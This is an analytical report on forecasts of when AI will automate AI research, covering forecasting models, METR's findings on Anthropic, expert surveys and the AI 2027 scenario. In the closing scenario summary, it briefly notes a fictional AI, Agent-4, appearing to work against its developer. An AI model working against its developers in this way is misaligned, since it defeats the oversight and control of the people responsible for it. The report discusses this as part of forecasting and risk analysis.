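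A bigger problem is whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Suppose AI is twelve doublings short of an AC and the next doubling will take four months. If every doubling takes four months, the AC arrives in 48 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in 29 months, and if each takes 10% more, it arrives in 86 months. The evidence so far doesn't show which is right. METR's note reports that changing this one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

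The first *AI 2027* model had the same weakness, as the blogger titotal argued in a long critique in June 2025. In one of its curves, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, such a curve reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months, whatever the starting point. An AI whose present horizon was about 4,000 times shorter would need twelve more doublings, but it would reach the same target only eight months later. titotal objected that the shape of the curve largely determined the answer and that the forecasters had little evidence for that shape. Lifland acknowledged and corrected some errors but still defended a curve that speeds up, because the horizon must become infinite if AI ever beats people at tasks of every length. His argument doesn't establish when the speedup starts or how steep it is.

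The revenue method links the leading AI company's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses how much a company with an AC would earn, then converts that revenue to a score. If the guess were thirty times today's revenue, a company would reach it in 1.9 years by growing 6x a year, or in 1.5 years by growing 10x a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on many things besides capability, such as how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

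Total revenue can also be a misleading measure of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Anthropic was growing about 10x a year and OpenAI 3–4x, so Anthropic's rising share would have sped up total growth even if neither company's growth rate had risen.

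### The uplift calculation

The forecasters prefer a third method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced in August. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. If U is today's uplift, A the uplift that corresponds to an AC and D the doubling time in months, then:

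months until the AC = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for today's uplift, five months for the doubling time and 20x for the AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, that takes 21 months, from mid-August 2026 to May 2028. The other rows in the table each change one input.

| Change | Months to AC | Date |
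|---|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| AC needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The required uplift, which nobody can measure yet, affects the forecast least. The full AI Futures Model puts it at 32x, and using that figure instead shifts the forecast by only four months. Today's uplift matters much more, and researchers could in principle measure it now.

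Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR study of programmers found 1.04–1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a literal 4x would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

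Kokotajlo's growth rate also relies on staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. He lengthened this to five months, partly because Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend and partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He reasonably argues that if staff always report four times the true gain, the doubling time is still right. But the error may not have stayed constant, since the earlier figure was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a different kind of average.

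All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the AC, which made him more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the inputs to each method himself and all three depend on the same underlying progress in AI. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his own inputs.

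### METR's simpler model

Kwa thought the larger model was too sensitive to time horizons, so he built an eight-parameter model for METR that leaves them out and makes several cautious assumptions. In his model, AI never automates all of AI research, and once it has automated most tasks, the people doing the rest limit how fast research goes. If f is the share of tasks that AI can do, human research effort goes 1/(1 − f) times further. Automating half the tasks doubles what the same effort achieves, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

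The speed of software progress (its growth rate, not its total) is:

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and S is the efficiency of AI software. The exponents α and ζ set how much it helps to add researchers and computing power, and β sets how quickly discoveries get harder. The ratio of automated to remaining tasks, f/(1 − f), grows in proportion to effective compute raised to the power v, so v sets how quickly better AI automates more tasks.

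The median run reaches 99% automation in late 2032. Kwa assumes that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing 5x a year and computing power 2.6x, so effective compute was growing 13x. If AI could already do half the tasks then, and v is one third, a rough estimate is that the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks would take 3 × ln 99 / ln 13, or 5.4 years, to rise from 1 to 99. That gives a date of mid-2031, within about a year and a half of the full model's, even though the estimate leaves out both AI's help with research and the growing difficulty of discoveries. Most of the forecast therefore comes from ordinary growth in effective compute, so doubts about the feedback loop are not enough to reject it without a reason to expect that growth to stop.

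In the same equation, when AI does nearly all the tasks, doubling software efficiency multiplies research speed by 2^(αv) through automation and divides it by 2^β because discoveries get harder. With fixed numbers of people and chips, progress accelerates only if αv is larger than β. In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35 and v at most 0.67, so αv is at most about 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. Progress therefore always slows within these ranges unless chips or people are added. With mid-range values (α = 0.2, v = 0.4, β = 0.6), each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 30%.

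Even so, Kwa expects research output to grow 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, mostly because companies keep adding chips, so AI could transform research without a software-only singularity.

The AI Futures Model can produce one because it drops two of Kwa's restrictions. AI can replace the last human coders, so people no longer limit the pace of research, and its research taste can keep improving past the best human's. Full automation alone would have little effect under Kwa's other numbers, because acceleration would then require α to exceed β, and their ranges barely overlap. The main disagreement is therefore about research taste. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful, and designing an evaluation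 is closer to a research leader's work than those tasks are.

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This is a strong claim to base on a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up, and he puts little weight on its exact dates. He also says nobody can test the model properly against past data because AI did little AI research before 2025, a problem the larger model also has.

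### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project's published dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table gives medians. The forecasters used "AGI" to mean TED-AI. The April 2026 dates for TED-AI are the December 2025 dates moved earlier by about a year and a half, the shift the forecasters stated.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI 2028 | Superhuman coder 2030, AGI 2031 |
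| December 2025 | AC late 2029, AGI December 2030 | AC early 2032, AGI January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC mid-2028, AGI about mid-2029 | AC mid-2030, AGI about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | SAR end of 2028 | SAR about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

In December 2025, Kokotajlo said that events were moving "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The new model's displayed dates were May 2031 for the AC and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("AGI in 2031, ASI in 2034?") by 一色 (2026). Lifland's own date for the AC was later because he allowed for mistakes in the model.

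By April the forecasters thought coding had progressed faster than they expected. METR had published a new version of its horizon measurements that showed a faster trend, and recent models had kept to that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had also reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The AI Futures Project gave only a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting that research would soon be automated, because many other researchers disagreed.

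The August update changed the dates only slightly. The first *AI 2027* model had put a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland had chosen 2030 instead. In the update, he thought his later date looked closer to the truth. Three months later, he expected a SAR in 2027. A SAR would have to code at least as well as an AC, so if he is right, even the model's date was too late.

The forecasters changed their dates each time in response to new evidence, and they gave their reasons. But the dates depend so heavily on recent growth rates that a few months of fast or slow progress can move them by years, and that could happen again in the next few months.

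### METR's report on Anthropic

The evidence behind the November change came from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

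That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty about the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

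Anthropic's own estimates had been rising too. Zvi reports that its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. A later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The estimates roughly agree, but they aren't independent because they come from overlapping data at one company.

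*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version was more cautious, describing AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

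METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that training compute wasn't growing faster than before, which rules out one alternative explanation, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview jumped ahead because it belonged to a new class of larger models, in which case growth could fall back towards the old trend. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises for the tests in its own index. METR's finding on compute is evidence against larger models explaining the whole year's acceleration, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic optimises for those tests.

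Staff estimates are too weak to fill the gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

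Yet METR's main estimate seems to require an uplift almost that large. Lifland and colleagues derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x from the report, which is close to what you get by taking 80% of a 0.9 increase (0.72). In Kwa's equation, speeding up research by 1.7x through automation alone requires making human effort go 1.7^(1/α) times further. If α is 0.35, the top of his range, that multiple is 4.6 and AI does 78% of research tasks. If α is 0.25, the multiple is 8.4 and AI does 88%. Kwa estimated that AI's share was 25–50% for January 2026. Either AI took over research work extremely quickly during 2026, or extra labour speeds up research more than he assumed, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

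Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He promised a separate company analysis and said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR.

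### The November revision and its critics

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days after METR's report. In August they had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. They now estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of that scenario. They estimated the SAR's arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
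| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

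Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's account of its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent methods would be. Davidson's model also assumes the point in dispute, that software progress can sustain itself without more chips.

The February 2027 date deserves particular caution. The forecasters got it by running their existing model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7x. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed by November. A model that gives such a low chance to something that then happens may be wrong in a way that also affects the few runs that matched. In the typical run they kept, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what McCandlish said about AI's contributions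 to training. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later. They looked for the fault in their model but came to no firm conclusion.

Zvi thinks the revision is in the right direction but that some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many forecasters should have revised their forecasts earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

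How much to revise a forecast depends on which figure in METR's range is right. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15–1.3x during 2026. If the total acceleration is 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, then AI sped up progress by 1.24x, which is within Greenblatt's range. The 1.4x figure that includes other companies gives 1.32x, just above his range. Neither figure gives much reason to expect the SAR years sooner, though 1.9x would be a good reason to.

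METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in the conclusion. A SAR in late 2027 would come at or just after the end of those twelve months.

The model's February date, by which half of its surviving runs have a SAR, will be the first that can be checked. By mid-2027, most of the other methods' dates will be only months away. If Anthropic's researchers are still choosing the experiments then, the most aggressive runs will have been wrong, although a SAR in late 2027 would still be possible.

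## Expert surveys and forecasting platforms

The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, but most respondents to expert surveys expect comparable milestones years or decades later. A survey combines the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people, so it depends less on one group's assumptions than a forecasting model does. Its results still depend heavily on how the questions are worded, who replies and when.

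### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers new questions about AI every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts who took part in August and September 2025. They included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. The participants also included 58 superforecasters (people who had predicted events unusually well in earlier tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public.

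The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the wording of a question about AGI that the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The institute's cost limit and 90% standard for AGI apply to a publicly sold system, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation.

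The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it lowers the experts' probability of agreement to about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median at around 2057. This adjustment is approximate because each figure it uses is a median of many people's answers.

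The question also asks panellists to predict each other's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will argue until 2045 about whether it has arrived should answer 2045. This type of question is easy to misreport. In a question about the state of AI in 2030, panellists estimated what share of the panel would choose each description. The institute first presented their answers as ordinary probabilities, then changed the wording after readers pointed out the error.

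### What the panel expects by 2030

Shorter-range forecasts are easier to compare with the trends. The median expert gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave the same odds by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours.

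Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings. At METR's rate for the whole period since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, AI would reach 8 hours in August 2027. The experts' date of 2030 implies that doublings will be at least 18 months apart.

They expected much faster progress in 2026, with the 80% horizon reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year, more than doubling in about eight months. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 is about the same proportional increase, yet the experts' median date leaves three to four years for it. Some of them may expect progress to stall, or may doubt that METR can measure such long horizons. But many probably answered the two questions separately without checking that their answers were consistent, so the 2030 date is weak evidence of a coming slowdown.

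The experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"). The public's median forecast was 10%.

Economists expect AI progress to have little effect on growth. In *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, Swedroe summarises a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of about 560 economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and 61% of economists expected moderate or rapid progress. Yet the experts' median growth forecast was 2.5% a year, close to the historical trend. Moderate or rapid AI progress is compatible with growth at that rate. For example, if AI helps with 18% of working hours and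 makes people 20% more productive during them, total output rises by 3.6%, or less than one percentage point a year over four or five years.

The panel's best-known science forecast is about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The experts answered a year before GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so they would probably give a much higher chance now.

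Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The spread was wide, which a single median does not show, but the vast majority of the panel's forecasts still fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

The panel's views are changing slowly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, it rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technologies, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now give a 70% chance that AI will reach level 8 or higher by 2040. Most evidently think AI can be as important as electricity without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

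### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio reports that 10% of those invited replied and that the analysis used 1,580 responses.

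The surveys ask about human-level AI in two ways, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording. One question asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The first question tells respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

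| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 survey's date for every task was 2061, which was 45 years away, while respondents in 2024 thought this milestone was 18 years away. Logically, the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for every task. Some respondents got the question about tasks and others got the one about occupations, so the gap between the two dates doesn't mean that individuals contradicted themselves. Both groups came from the same pool, so the wording is the most likely cause. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate problems like those in AI tests, while "all occupations" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. According to Portfolio, the team that ran the survey doesn't know why the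 gap is so large.

The reported dates also depend on how the answers are combined. Half of the respondents give the years by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half give its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. Suppose three people put the chance by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 10%. The average is 43% but the median is 30%, so a confident minority can change the average substantially.

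AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 answers. It combined the two questions, used more flexible curves and took medians instead of averages. The combined forecast reached 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The older method had given an 80% date of 2843 for all occupations, which mostly reflects the long tail of the fitted curves, because nobody can usefully forecast that far ahead. According to the reanalysis, people report the earlier "every task" date far more often than the date for all occupations. In the newest survey these dates are 2042 and 2098, so quoting only the first leaves out a much later forecast.

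For the years before 2030, the low end of the distribution is more useful than the median. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2027, but gave the same chance for all occupations only by 2037. They also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model.

In the newest survey, respondents' median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The question had no deadline, so the figure isn't a forecast for 2030.

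### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus and change their forecast at any time, so its medians can change within days of news. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a median of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Both medians predate METR's November report on Anthropic, so they don't show how forecasters responded to it.

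The weaker question requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person) and do well on a language-understanding test and the mathematics part of the SAT. It must also learn to explore every room of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game. The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, assemble a complicated model car with robotic hardware, and score highly on tests of academic knowledge and programming.

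These rules are concrete enough to grade, but each date depends on the last requirement to be met. AI companies have little reason to run a formal Turing test or teach their best model an old video game, so the weaker question could stay open long after AI is able to pass. The stronger question could stay open after AI can do all desk work because it also requires robotics. The October 2032 date is therefore not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's dates for AI that matches top experts at cognitive tasks.

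During 2022, the median for the weaker question fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s as new models came out. The median for the stronger question was several decades away in 2020. By 2023 it had fallen to the early 2030s, and it was still there in July 2026.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that platforms like Metaculus cover only a few general-interest questions and that disputes over resolution criteria make them frustrating to use. He also reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions.

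### Why surveys give later dates than models

Two more polls show how much the answer can vary. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an earlier open survey of predictions for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, and 22% of them thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of AI's greatest risk"). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

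| Who answered | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Participants in the open survey for 2025 | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | Median 2030 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | Median October 2032 |
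| Researchers polled by Cybernews, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks | 66% say it exists or will within five years |

Stricter definitions explain part of the spread. Cybernews asked about a wide range of tasks, whereas LEAP requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI can't master is enough to delay AGI. AI Impacts also includes physical work. But participants in the open survey used a demanding definition, at least for cognitive tasks, and still gave 2030. The difference between their forecast and that of the LEAP experts must come mostly from who answered.

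People who volunteer for a survey about AI progress probably follow the subject closely and may expect faster progress than most. Other samples have the opposite bias. Portfolio says AI Impacts probably surveys too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because it finds participants through conferences where those companies now publish less. Economists and think-tank staff made up more than half of LEAP's experts in its second wave.

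Interviews show a similar divide. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so researchers can doubt that it will bring explosive growth and still think it dangerous. Company researchers have better evidence because they see unreleased models, but they also have careers and often money invested in rapid progress.

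Slow publication makes survey results out of date. AI Impacts published its newest survey 21 months after researchers answered it in December 2024. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models improved by about 25 points in that time, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The survey's "every task" date, 2042, was five years earlier than the date in the previous survey, taken 14 months before. If the date kept moving at that rate, researchers asked in September 2026 would have said about 2034 or 2035. Two surveys are a poor basis for a trend, but the same researchers would probably give a date earlier than 2042 today.

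Models and surveys also differ in their policy assumptions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows AI down, but LEAP's AGI question doesn't set that condition, so a panellist who expects governments to slow AI down should give a later date. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume no major disruption to science, which makes its dates somewhat closer to the model-based ones.

Researchers disagree about the feedback loop at the centre of the models. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 of them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, and 47% thought it unlikely. Another group gave a median estimate of a 20% chance that progress would speed up dramatically, such as tenfold, within two years of machines being able to do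 every task better than people, and an 80% chance within thirty years. AI did little AI research when these people answered, so some may have changed their minds after the METR report. But researchers can accept that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic and still doubt that this will quickly transform the rest of science.

### Few forecasts cover regulation to 2030

There are few published probabilities for AI laws, treaties or licensing systems by 2030. Most available forecasts have a much earlier deadline or cover broader questions.

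The forecasting platform run by RAND, a policy research organisation, includes some questions on regulation. One, listed in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, was whether the US federal government would enact a law before 1 January 2026 that "substantively regulates or authorizes regulation of artificial intelligence systems or their development". With 26 days left, the consensus forecast was 1%. Another was whether the United States would introduce new or expanded export controls in 2025 on advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

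A forecast for such a short period can't be extrapolated to 2030. If the chance of a law were 1% in every 26-day period, it would come to about 43% over four years. But the 1% mostly reflected how little Congress could do in the last weeks of 2025, and the chance will change with elections, accidents and public opinion. Forecasters might also disagree over whether a law that only stops the states from regulating AI "substantively regulates" it.

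In LEAP's ninth wave, panellists forecast when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A restriction is easier to observe than the quality of a law, but it could be a court order, an export rule or a refused licence. Even a well-founded date for the first restriction would therefore be of little help in predicting whether governments will create a licensing system.

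In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over a period that MIT Sloan gives as five years, which covers 2029. The experts thought 18 of the risks were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continued without further intervention, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). With reasonable, cost-effective measures, the number fell to five. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, so a very costly cyberattack would qualify even if nobody died. The estimates suggest that experts think policy could reduce the risks considerably, but they don't include the probability that governments will adopt the measures.

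In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts about AI and the global order in 2035. Almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. AI researchers are divided over whether to slow down. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower progress. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9% between 2023 and 2024.

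In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that political outcomes are much harder to predict than capabilities, because methods that work for technical trends often give the wrong answer about politics. Laws don't follow a growth curve that a forecaster can extend. A bill can fail for years and then pass within weeks of an accident, so the most useful forecasts would be conditional, such as the chance of a licensing law by 2029 if an AI system causes a major disaster first. AI forecasters could answer thousands of such questions cheaply, but Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the things researchers have yet to show they can do well.

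## Written scenarios of the years to 2030

Because politics is so hard to extrapolate, most published work on how governments might react to fast AI progress is in written scenarios. Scenario writers can describe how a theft, a leak or a wave of cyberattacks leads to a new law, which trend lines can't show.

Teams commonly build scenarios in one of two ways. A small team can tell one story step by step, asking at each date what the main companies and governments would probably do next. This commits the team to dates that readers can check. Or a team can pick the few things it is most unsure about, such as how fast AI improves and how many companies control it, and write a story for each of several combinations, which covers more of what might happen than a single story does.

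### A story in which AI overtakes people during 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and they warn that this part is much less certain. They thought AI could plausibly develop up to five times slower or faster than it does in the story's 2027.

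The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and its Chinese competitor DeepCent.

| Date in the story | AI | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI coding assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster | No direct role yet |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent is about six months behind | China starts to nationalise AI research and builds a huge computing zone at a nuclear power plant |
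| Late 2026 | A cheap model upsets the job market for junior programmers | The US Defense Department gives OpenBrain more work |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress | China steals Agent-2, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any person | No new step; in February the president chose to hold off on nationalising OpenBrain |
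| August 2027 | AI does every part of AI research as well as the best people | The White House plans for a seizure of rival companies' datacentres, strikes on Chinese ones and a possible treaty |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 appears to be working against OpenBrain | After a leak, officials join company managers on an Oversight Committee |

In the scenario, the step from the best coder to the best researcher takes only five months. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that people alone would need about three and a half years, and that AI would make the work 5 to 25 times faster.

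In the story, American officials mostly react to events. They tighten OpenBrain's security after China takes a model, and they join its management after a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*. Rival companies ask for regulation in July 2027, too late to get it. Congress issues subpoenas, but no licensing law passes before superintelligence arrives. The government relies on defence contracts and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry.

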